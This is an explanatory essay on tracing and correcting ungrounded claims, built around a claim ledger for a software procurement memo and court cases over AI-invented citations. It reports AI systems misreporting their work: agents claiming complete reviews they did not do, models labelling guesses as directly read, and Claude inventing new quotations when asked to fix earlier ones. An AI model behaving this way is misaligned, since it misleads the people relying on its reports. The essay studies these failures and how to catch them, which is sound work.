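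A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), covers citations. Under it, a citation includes the originator, title, date and any page number, and should point to the most original source suitable for use. An analyst who found the 40 per cent saving in a magazine would trace it to the Tarnbrook brochure. The agency must also keep a record of any source that may change, such as a web page, for at least a year. Such a record would show which hallucination rate OpenAI's Astra announcement gave on the day someone cited it. A newer standard, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to December 2024, covers open sources. According to Pangea Research, it also sets out how analysts should document their use of AI tools.

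Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the ideas behind ICD 203 also apply outside government, but this is professional opinion, not a measurement of results. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that ICD 203 itself rests on assumptions, including that people can apply its standards consistently. The directives are a good model for what to record, but they aren't evidence that recording it makes conclusions more accurate.

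### Six statuses for a claim

A claim ledger applies the same distinctions to a piece of work. It lists each claim with its source, the passage relied on, the date and one of six statuses.

| Status | When to use it | Wording in the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Read directly | The writer has read a passage that supports the claim as worded | A plain statement |
| Reported by an interested party | A passage supports the claim, but only someone with a stake in it vouches for it | "According to the brochure, …" |
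| Inferred | The claim follows from other rows by a stated step | The result, with the step shown |
| Assumed | The writer adopts the claim without a source so the argument can proceed | "We assume that …" |
| Unverified | Nobody has found a passage that supports the claim | Omitted, or turned into a question |
| Out of date | A source supports the claim, but a newer one has replaced it | Omitted, or given as history |

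A writer can keep an assumption in the text because the argument needs it and readers can reject it, but should leave out an unverified claim until someone finds a source for it.

A claim's status depends on its exact wording. "The brochure gives a saving of 40 per cent" counts as read directly, but "the product saves 40 per cent" is only reported by an interested party. An inference can't be more reliable than the claims it is based on, so its entry has to list them.

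### The procurement memo as a ledger

Here is a ledger for the Tarnbrook memo, including the claims from the faulty draft.

| | Claim | Source and date | Passage or calculation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A subscription costs £11.50 per user per month | Contract, 2026, page 6 | "£11.50 per user per month" | Read directly |
| 2 | A subscription costs £9 per user per month | Price list, January 2025 | "£9 per user per month" | Out of date, replaced by row 1 |
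| 3 | The program costs £55,200 a year for 400 users | Row 1 | 400 × £11.50 × 12 | Inferred |
| 4 | It cuts managers' time on rotas by 40 per cent | Brochure, undated | "cuts the time managers spend on rotas by 40 per cent" | Reported by an interested party |
| 5 | Managers spend 6,000 hours a year on rotas, at £25 an hour | None | None | Assumed |
| 6 | A saving of about 37 per cent would cover the cost | Rows 3 and 5 | £55,200 ÷ £150,000 | Inferred |
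| 7 | The head of payroll complained that the payroll software could not read the exports | Meeting notes, February 2026 | The complaint, as minuted | Read directly |
| 8 | The supplier must respond to urgent faults within one hour | Contract, 2026, page 4 | Telephone hours only | Unverified |
| 9 | More than 300 clinics use the program | None of the five files | None | Unverified |
| 10 | Hallam and Oduya found that automated rotas reduce missed shifts | No match in a library catalogue | None | Unverified |

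The purchasing manager can now write the memo from the ledger.

> Tarnbrook Rota costs £11.50 per user per month under this year's contract, or £55,200 a year for 400 users. According to the supplier's brochure, it cuts the time managers spend on rotas by 40 per cent. We did not measure this in our trial. We assume that managers spend 6,000 hours a year on rotas and that an hour of their time costs £25. On that basis, a saving of about 37 per cent would cover the cost. If they spend only 5,000 hours, the saving would have to be about 44 per cent, which is more than the supplier claims. The head of payroll has complained that our payroll software could not read the program's exports. Before we sign, we should ask the supplier to state in the contract how quickly it must respond to urgent faults.

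The sentence about 5,000 hours follows the ICD 203 rule on explaining what happens if an assumption is wrong. It also gives the manager a reason to check the assumed hours, because a modest error in them would reverse the financial case. The text omits rows 2, 9 and 10 and turns row 8 into a request to the supplier.

A ledger takes time, and listing every minor detail would make it harder to use. ODNI likewise asks analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources. For this memo, rows 1 and 3 to 6 matter most because they determine whether the purchase pays for itself.

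### Choosing the quotation before writing the sentence

Software can build part of the record of what supports each claim by reversing the usual order of work. A model first copies out the passages it intends to use, then writes each sentence from one or more of them. The software links each sentence to its passages, so a reader who selects a sentence sees the supporting text instead of a link to a whole document. *RAGSmith* (2025) mentions an early system, GopherCite, that quoted supporting passages and could decline to answer when the evidence was insufficient.

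*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) tested the approach on models that are now old. Its citations pointed to much shorter passages than those of other methods, which cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half. The text was as good as or better than that of the other methods, but citation accuracy hardly changed, so the measured benefit is faster checking. That could still matter a great deal, because readers open few citations when each one means searching a page.

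A quotation also gives a program something definite to look up. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) checks whether each quotation a model supplies occurs word for word in the source report:

grounding rate = exact matches ÷ quotations supplied × 100

If 18 of 20 quotations match their sources, the match rate is 90 per cent. This rate measures only whether the quoted words appear in the source, so the Tarnbrook brochure's promise to respond within one hour would count as a match even though it covers only premium support.

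Word matching is a weak test for single values too. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that agents entered in tool calls, such as a date or an account name. In the two test sets, 73 and 81 per cent of the values with a proper basis appeared in the conversation. But so did 51 and 57 per cent of the hallucinated ones, because models often take a value from one part of a conversation and use it for something else. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, word matching scored 0.67 and 0.73 at telling the two kinds of value apart. The paper's own detector, which uses context, scored 0.97 and 0.93.

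Asking a model to look for the exact words can make it a stricter checker, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found with legal citations. A revised prompt told models to check that quoted language appears on the cited page and not to accept a page merely because it covers the right topic. On the harder examples from legal briefs, GPT-4.1 then caught 87.0 per cent of the bad citations, up from 51.5 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged 30.8 per cent of the sound ones, up from 16.1 per cent. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, of which 10 are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. With the old prompt, the model would catch about 5 of the errors and flag 14 sound citations. With the new one, it would catch about 9 and flag 28. A lawyer would probably accept the extra work before filing, but a student checking an essay might not.

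### Answering only from the files, or saying "not found"

A system can also answer only from the documents supplied to it. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people recall past conversations. It retrieves the best-matching records and tells the model to answer only from them, without using background knowledge. The assistant declines to answer if no record matches well enough or if the records don't support the drafted answer. Every answer it gives includes a reference to the conversation it came from.

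A system that answers questions from stored records can fail by inventing a memory or by refusing to answer when the memory exists. *REMORA* counts these errors separately. The balance between them depends on how closely a record has to match the question.

| Setting | Invented answers | Needless refusals | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if an invention costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
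| Strict | 2 | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| Lenient | 10 | 2 | 12 | 52 |

The lenient setting is slightly better if the two errors are equally harmful, but the strict one is far better if an invented answer could lead someone to take the wrong medicine.

Telling a model that it may decline to answer does not always work, as the test with invented bacteria showed. The retrieval-status line for failed tool calls worked much better, perhaps because it listed the conditions that count as failure. A prompt for the procurement memo should therefore define "not found", for example as "no passage in the five files states the number of customers".

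Restricting the sources helps only if the right passage is among them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested the effect of placing the decisive passage in the context of two search agents. Compared with unaided search, accuracy rose by 26.0 points for an agent based on Nemotron and 57.1 points for one based on Qwen3.5. Adding a neutral passage instead made little difference, so the gain came from the evidence and not just from extra text. The trial had only about 25 questions per model, and the 95 per cent interval for Nemotron runs from 10 to 42 points. The researchers also already knew which passage was decisive, so the results show the most that choosing evidence first could achieve.

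Even then, in 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, although the decisive passage was already in its context. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents similarly kept querying a source after judging its results useless. When the researchers raised the action limit from 8 to 16, agents that had been told the limit made roughly twice as many calls but succeeded no more often. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt was not enough. Two Qwen3 models did switch promptly when they had a second search tool, which again suggests that a model needs a definite alternative. Software can provide one by ending the search itself and entering "unverified" in the ledger.

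### Ledgers that follow an agent's work

For an agent, the ledger also has to cover actions, such as opening a file or running a test. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its transcript unchanged. A second model then groups the records into steps and draws labelled links between them. A link may record that a command used a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from the final claim and follow the links back to the original records.

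In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to a software library and ran tests, which passed. It then noticed that it had not considered missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. Its final message reported one passing test run. The graph showed which run had checked the main function and which had checked the safeguard, so a reviewer could see what the reported pass covered.

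The examples show how the tool works, but they don't measure whether reviewers find more errors or save time. The copied records are reliable because fixed rules produce them. A model produces the links, which Kim, Miao and Liu acknowledge can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A link labelled "supports" is therefore a claim that a reviewer may have to check.

The experimental evidence is better for a ledger that the agent sees while it works. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answer must meet at least three separate conditions. For each condition, their ledger records what the search results show and what the agent believes. If the clinics wanted a program that met three conditions, an agent recommending Tarnbrook Rota might have the following ledger.

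| Condition | Evidence | Agent's belief | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs less than £12 per user per month | Satisfied | Satisfied | Verified |
| Exports to the clinics' payroll software | Refuted by the meeting notes | Satisfied | Overlooked refutation |
| Guarantees a response within one hour | Unknown | Satisfied | Bare assertion |

Ko and colleagues call an answer underverified if the evidence does not establish every condition. They built LiveLedger, in which a model updates the evidence column after every step and shows it to the agent. The results below are for 215 questions. ReAct is a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Tongyi DeepResearch is a trained research agent.

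| Agent | Underverified answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 39.1% |
| The same, made to search for longer | 52.9% | 41.3% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-20b | 62.8% | 36.3% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 51.4% | 58.9% |

LiveLedger greatly reduced underverified answers for one agent, slightly for another and hardly at all for the third, where the difference was one or two questions. For the large gpt-oss model, just making the agent search longer gave most of the same reduction, but it took an average of 70.5 turns, versus 41.6 with LiveLedger, and produced far fewer correct answers. The turn counts exclude the model's ledger updates, so they understate the work LiveLedger requires.

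The measurement for the large model, gpt-oss-120b, is also not fully independent. The same model ran the agent, updated its ledger and later judged which answers were underverified, so a misreading of a source could go uncaught at all three stages. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its judgements. The gain in correct answers is stronger evidence, because a different model, GPT-5, graded the answers.

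### Can a model label its own claims?

The main objection to all these ledgers is that a model can write "read directly" beside a guess, just as it can invent a fact. LiveLedger sometimes made this worse. When the smaller model kept the ledger, the share of cases with bare assertions rose by 7.9 percentage points for Tongyi DeepResearch and 5.6 for ReAct.

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, about 90 per cent of the claims it marks as 90 per cent certain should be true. *SeekerGym* (2026) applies this idea to searching by having models estimate how much of the relevant material they have found, then comparing the estimate with the true share.

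Agents' claims to have finished are unreliable. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle a patient's case over many steps, 717 final summaries clearly claimed that the work was complete, but in 233 of those cases (32 per cent) the agent had not achieved all the required outcomes. Claims matched the work done even less closely in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, where agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a result from another benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 per cent of attempts. These tests are demanding, so the rates won't apply to routine work, but they are a good reason not to accept "complete" or "verified" on an agent's word.

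Measuring a model's confidence by sampling several answers avoids relying on what the model writes about itself. But *Actionable Hallucination Detection* found that such methods performed even worse than matching words.

Labels are more trustworthy when a program calculates them from records that the model can't change. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that works this way. The software runs each tool call and stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts from the output. It signs the receipt with a code calculated from a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

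The model then writes its answer and labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a comparison, a statement from an outside source, an absence, or an ungrounded claim. A program checks the labels against the receipts. If the answer mentions five emails and the receipt records three, the program reports the mismatch. If the answer says a search found nothing, the receipt has to show zero results.

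In Basu's test, the system caught 94.2 per cent of references to invented tool calls, 87.6 per cent of wrong counts and 91.3 per cent of false claims that nothing was found. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Basu created the errors by altering correct answers, so real errors may be harder to catch. Models left out the labels in about 8 to 15 per cent of responses, and the system treats any such response as entirely ungrounded, including its true claims.

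Receipts do not show whether a source supports a claim. For an inference, NabaOS checks only that the facts behind it exist. The inference "Alice seems worried about the deadline" passes if Alice sent an email, whatever the email's tone. For an outside source, NabaOS confirms only that the agent fetched the page. The six ledger statuses have the same limits.

| Status | What a program can establish from records | What still needs judgement |
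|---|---|---|
| Read directly | The agent opened the file, and the quoted words are in it | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Reported by an interested party | The seller published the file | Whether anyone independent has checked the claim |
| Inferred | The arithmetic is correct | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Assumed | The row has no source | Whether the assumption is reasonable |
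| Unverified | The searches returned no match | Whether they covered the right places |
| Out of date | A later record covers the same item | Whether it replaces the earlier one |

In the Tarnbrook ledger, a program could reject the label "read directly" on any row without a matching quotation, recalculate the yearly cost and mark the £9 price for review because the contract is newer. It could also use the transcript to list the files the agent opened, replacing the agent's false statement that it reviewed all five. The purchasing manager would still have to notice that the one-hour promise applies to a service the clinics have not bought.

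## What should be done once an ungrounded claim is found?

Changing £9 to £11.50 in the procurement memo leaves the old price everywhere else it has been used. Suppose the purchasing manager has already sent the memo to the finance director, who put £43,200 for Tarnbrook Rota in next year's budget, and the agent has saved the old price in its notes.

### A correction procedure

| Step | Reason | For the £9 price |
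|---|---|---|
| Stop reuse | Each new copy is one more thing to correct | Mark the memo as under correction and stop the agent from using its note on the price |
| Identify the kind of failure | The repair depends on what went wrong | A real source that a newer one has replaced |
| Return to the source | The draft is not evidence for itself | Read the pricing clause on page 6 of the contract |
| Replace, qualify or delete the claim | Readers act on the sentence, whatever its citation | Write £11.50 and cite page 6 |
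| Trace what depended on it | Figures calculated from a wrong number stay wrong | Recalculate the yearly cost and the saving needed |
| Correct stored notes | The agent may otherwise bring the old price back | Mark the £9 note as superseded from 1 March 2026 and update the notes based on it |
| Have someone else recheck | People tend to overlook their own mistakes | A colleague opens page 6 and repeats the sums |
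| Tell those who relied on it | They can't fix an error they don't know about | Write to the finance director |

The order can change. If the finance director is about to approve the budget, the manager should send a one-line warning first and the new figures later.

Other faults in the memo need different repairs. The contract sets no response time, so the manager should delete the one-hour claim and ask the supplier. The manager should also add "according to the brochure" to the 40 per cent saving. For "I reviewed all five files", someone has to read the meeting notes that the agent skipped, not just reword the claim, because the notes contain a complaint that could change the recommendation.

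It is easy to correct an invented reference badly by deleting only the citation. If the manager deletes the article by Hallam and Oduya but keeps the sentence "Automated rotas reduce missed shifts", the claim still has no source, and readers have lost the clue that something was wrong. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers did much the same thing in a federal court in Oregon. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found that deleting fake cases while leaving the statements of law in place was no correction, and called it a cover-up.

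Tracing shows how much of the argument still holds. At £9, the program would pay for itself if it saved 29 per cent of the £150,000 that managers' time on rotas is assumed to cost. At £11.50, it would have to save 37 per cent. If the brochure's figure of 40 per cent is right, the clinics' annual gain falls from £16,800 to £4,800. The recommendation may stand, but any sentence that calls the saving comfortable has to be removed.

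The message to the finance director could read:

> The memo on Tarnbrook Rota gave a price of £9 per user per month, taken from an old price list. The price in this year's contract is £11.50. The yearly cost for 400 users is £55,200, not £43,200, so the budget is £12,000 short. The program now has to save 37 per cent of managers' time on rotas to cover its cost, up from 29 per cent. We have not tested the supplier's claim that it saves 40 per cent.

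This covers what was wrong, where the right figure comes from and what the reader has to change. The manager should also keep the faulty memo, with a dated note at the top, so that anyone who questions the budget later can see which version it was based on.

### Why the same model is a poor choice for the repair

A Louisiana lawyer named Wilkins had Claude write a brief for a personal injury case, *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*. A law clerk found invented quotations in the draft. Wilkins gave Claude the list of errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. According to the court's account, reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), Claude made up more material instead of correcting the errors. The judge fined Wilkins $1,000 on 18 May 2026. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*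 (2026) adds that the judge had found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

The clerk had done the hard part by finding the errors. But asking a model to correct a quotation assumes that a correct version exists, and a model without the ruling in its context can only write another plausible one. The same thing can happen when someone asks a model to confirm its own work. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) records that in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers answered doubts about their invented cases by filing supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In April 2026, a U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2026) in Louisiana criticised a lawyer whose follow-up filing, written by AI and not reviewed, was also misleading.

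Early research explains why a second attempt does so little. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to school mathematics problems without outside help. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round and to 89.0 after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers used the answer key to limit revision to the wrong answers, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. These results are old, and a quotation is harder to correct than a sum, because a model can redo a sum once the error is identified but can't work out what a judge wrote.

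RARR, a system that Gao, Dai and colleagues presented in 2022, checks a model's finished text against web search results. It turns the passage into questions, searches for each one and uses a model to judge whether the results disagree with the passage. It edits the text only where they disagree, changes as little as possible and lists the evidence for the reader. This made more of the text attributable to sources while preserving most of the original wording. A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, similarly concluded that correction works where reliable feedback comes from outside the model, and that there was little good evidence that models can supply this feedback themselves on ordinary tasks.

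*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer. Models corrected it far less often when it was in their own answer, and adding the word "Wait" removed most of the difference. So part of the weakness is that models don't start looking for the error. A different model or a fresh conversation may help with that, but neither can supply a missing fact. Rao and Callison-Burch supplied the facts by giving models a database record to copy from, which improved the models' reference entries.

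Even then, a correction can fix only the problems that the evidence addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the 2026 paper on fabricated web addresses, also gave models a tool that tests whether a link works, which cut dead links to under 1 per cent. But a model can pass this test by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, even if the page doesn't support the sentence. For the £9 price, it would be reasonable to give the model page 6 of the contract and ask for a corrected paragraph, as long as a person then checks the result against that page. Wilkins now plans to have "a human with a law degree" make the final check.

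### What courts have recorded

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. It held 2,022 cases on 5 September 2026. Vaquill AI counted 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Blaze News' own source therefore doesn't support its headline, *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

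Legal Reader (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in such cases. Fabricated citations made up 53 per cent, misrepresentations of real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. Looking up each case name would expose the fabricated citations but could miss nearly half of the errors, since the cases in the other two groups may well exist. Blaze News counts only about 30 instances of outdated advice and 15 of repealed law, probably more because these errors are hard to detect than because they are rare. An opposing lawyer notices at once when a cited case can't be found, but a repealed statute is easy to find and looks genuine.

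Most penalties are modest. In Vaquill AI's count, 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers have a dollar figure. The median is $3,000, and the largest, in *Couvrette*, is $110,204.38. These figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries, and some entries record only a warning.

What lawyers did after someone noticed the problem often affected the outcome.

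| Case | Conduct after the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Stood by the invented cases | $5,000, and letters to the client and to the judges falsely named as authors |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Found the problem before a hearing, didn't tell the court and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Gave the court an evasive explanation | $2,500 |
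| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Brooks v. Lowes* (2026) | Took full responsibility | $1,000 and a three-hour course |

The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both said that more openness might have brought a lighter penalty. The *Lnu* court also told lawyers to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose where the error came from. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets the baseline, while candour, delay, concealment and blaming others often affect how severe the consequences are. The cases differ in many other ways, including the number of invented citations, so the table can't show how much an honest admission reduces the penalty.

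Judges can also respond very differently to similar errors. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a majority of the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called an astonishing number of bad citations. A federal judge in Maine required a course and new office procedures instead of a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). A month later, a judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers from both sides of one case a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district for two years.

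### Is the number of cases rising or falling?

Legal Reader gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, and says the problem is accelerating. Keckley (2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be right, because if cases peaked in the first quarter of 2026, the total for the first half could easily exceed that for all of 2025 even though the numbers had begun to fall.

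The fall may also shrink as more cases are added to the database. Charlotin relies partly on other people to report cases, so some decisions enter the list months late. By 10 October, the database held 392 more American cases than the total of Legal Reader's figures for 2025 and early 2026. Some of those date from before 2025 and others from after June, but an unknown number are late additions to the periods those figures cover. For the same reason, a third-quarter count made in October is probably too low.

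Neither count measures how often people file invented citations. A case enters the list only if someone notices the error and the court discusses it more than briefly. Judges used to the problem may stop writing about each instance, which would lower the count even if filings did not change. Improved models, at least the free ones, are unlikely to explain a fall. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, significantly worse than the rate reached through earlier improvements. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

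### A judge's order with the same faults

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and Wingate says the draft reached the public docket by mistake.

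Almost every step of the correction then went wrong. When the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order with a new version, gave it the original date and removed the old one from public view. The state asked him to restore the original for the record. He refused, calling the errors clerical and writing that "no further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. The new version still cited an appeal court case that does not exist, and a local newspaper questioned that citation within days. The first version is in the record only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to one of their motions.

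On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction Wingate had issued in the case and ordered a different judge to take over. According to passages from the opinion in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), Wingate had cut out the false facts "without explaining why the order should still stand" once they were gone. The appeals judges took this as a sign that he might find it hard to set aside conclusions he had drawn from them. In terms of the procedure above, he deleted the claims but did not trace what depended on them.

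The appeals court based its decision partly on the AI errors, but it also rejected Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph of the opinion. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate. Even so, Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the blocked parts of the law can now take effect unless the plaintiffs obtain a rehearing.

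According to Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), a second clerk in Wingate's office now reviews every draft independently, and the office prints each cited case and attaches it to the final draft. Printing the cases is a good rule for any document with legal citations, because an invented case cannot be printed. In a letter written three months after the order, Wingate said he had introduced these measures immediately.

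Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes another judge with this problem. The judge, from Oklahoma, told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

### Bans, rejections and retractions in publishing

Some academic venues have also introduced penalties. The preprint site arXiv now bans authors for one year if their submissions contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. The organisers of ACL 2026, the main conference on language technology, rejected papers with invented references without a full review. Both measures apply before or at submission, so they don't change papers that are already public.

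A journal can correct a published paper if its argument holds without the invented reference. If the argument depended on invented work, the journal can retract the paper, which withdraws its findings but normally leaves it online with a notice. PNAS retracted the commentary with references from Copilot. Such action is still rare. In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

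An editor who finds one invented reference among fifty has to check what relied on it, like the purchasing manager. If the reference supported a remark in the introduction, removing the remark may be enough. If it supplied the dose used in an experiment, every later result is in doubt. The number of invented references doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a rule that rejects any paper above a fixed number will be too harsh on some authors and too lenient with others.

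### Deloitte's corrected report

Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department on the computer system that penalises people on benefits who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

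This correction was better than Wingate's first attempt because readers learned that the report had changed and that a model had been involved. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge was not convinced, noting that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. Searching for sources to fit a finished sentence is the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues describe, and here it happened during the correction.

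The recommendations may still be sound, because consultants also draw on interviews and the client's own files, which no reference list would show. But a reader can't confirm whether they are from a statement that nothing of substance has changed. The department could have checked if it had been given a list matching each recommendation to its evidence before and after the correction.

### Who changes their behaviour

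Penalties work best on people who expect to return to the same court or publisher. AEI describes how a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned the lawyer T. Michael Morgan in 2025 over a filing with eight cases invented by his firm's own AI system. In May a Massachusetts judge cited that episode in refusing to let him appear in another case, and noted that he had not shown that he had learned from his mistakes. ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations* reports that two lawyers for the city of New Orleans resigned after a filing with nine invented citations. Consequences like these probably matter more than fines. If one in twenty filings with an invented citation led to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine would be $150 per filing, less than many lawyers charge for an hour of checking.

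People who represent themselves, who make up 59 per cent of the American cases, are harder to deter because they have no licence to lose and many will go to court only once in their lives. Clear instructions on court forms would probably reach more of them than a fine imposed on somebody else.

Penalties can also harm people who did not make the mistake. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* describes another Louisiana case, in which a judge ignored several of the plaintiffs' arguments because their law firms had signed a brief with invented citations, and dismissed the suit partly for that reason. Judges can avoid harming clients this way by fining the lawyer and still deciding the case on its merits. The judge in *Brooks* granted part of the motion that the faulty brief supported.

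### Who gets wrongly accused

An accusation needs a source, like any other claim. In a February 2026 opinion, the Fifth Circuit mentioned that a district judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in an election case, and added that whether it was the case under appeal "is uncertain". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, argues that the newspaper article did not support the court's hint of misconduct. Zeller is a commentator and a lawyer at a technology company, but the court itself conceded that the link was unproven.

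The use of AI is often inferred. Of the 587 database entries that involve American lawyers, 321 list the tool as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified". A court can avoid the question by penalising the failure to check, because a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case has broken that duty whoever invented it. For an arXiv ban or a conference rejection, the greater risk is that the reference does exist, since checking tools flag many sound references. Asking the author for a copy of the work before imposing a penalty takes a few minutes and can prevent a mistaken year-long ban.

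### What stays uncorrected

Fining the author doesn't correct the document. The sanctioned brief usually remains in the court file, and the order that exposes an invented case often prints its name and citation. Legal databases then have to decide how to display a citation to a case that doesn't exist, a problem that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines. A careless display could help the invented case spread, because a later search for its name would return a real court document that mentions it.

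The letters in *Mata* came closest to a full correction. The judge required the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. With a fine alone, none of these people would have been notified. Journals could similarly notify researchers who cited a corrected paper, and an agent's developer could list every report that used a faulty note.

Penalties can discourage correction. An author who reports an invented reference in one of their old papers may face a ban, while one who stays silent will probably face no penalty, because publishers have acted on so few affected papers. Courts reduce this problem when they treat prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, as the *Fletcher* and *Lnu* opinions suggest they would. A publisher could go further and promise a correction notice instead of a ban to authors who report their own errors before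 anyone else does. The clinics would be wise to treat their staff the same way, because the finance director will learn about the £9 price only if the purchasing manager is willing to admit the mistake.
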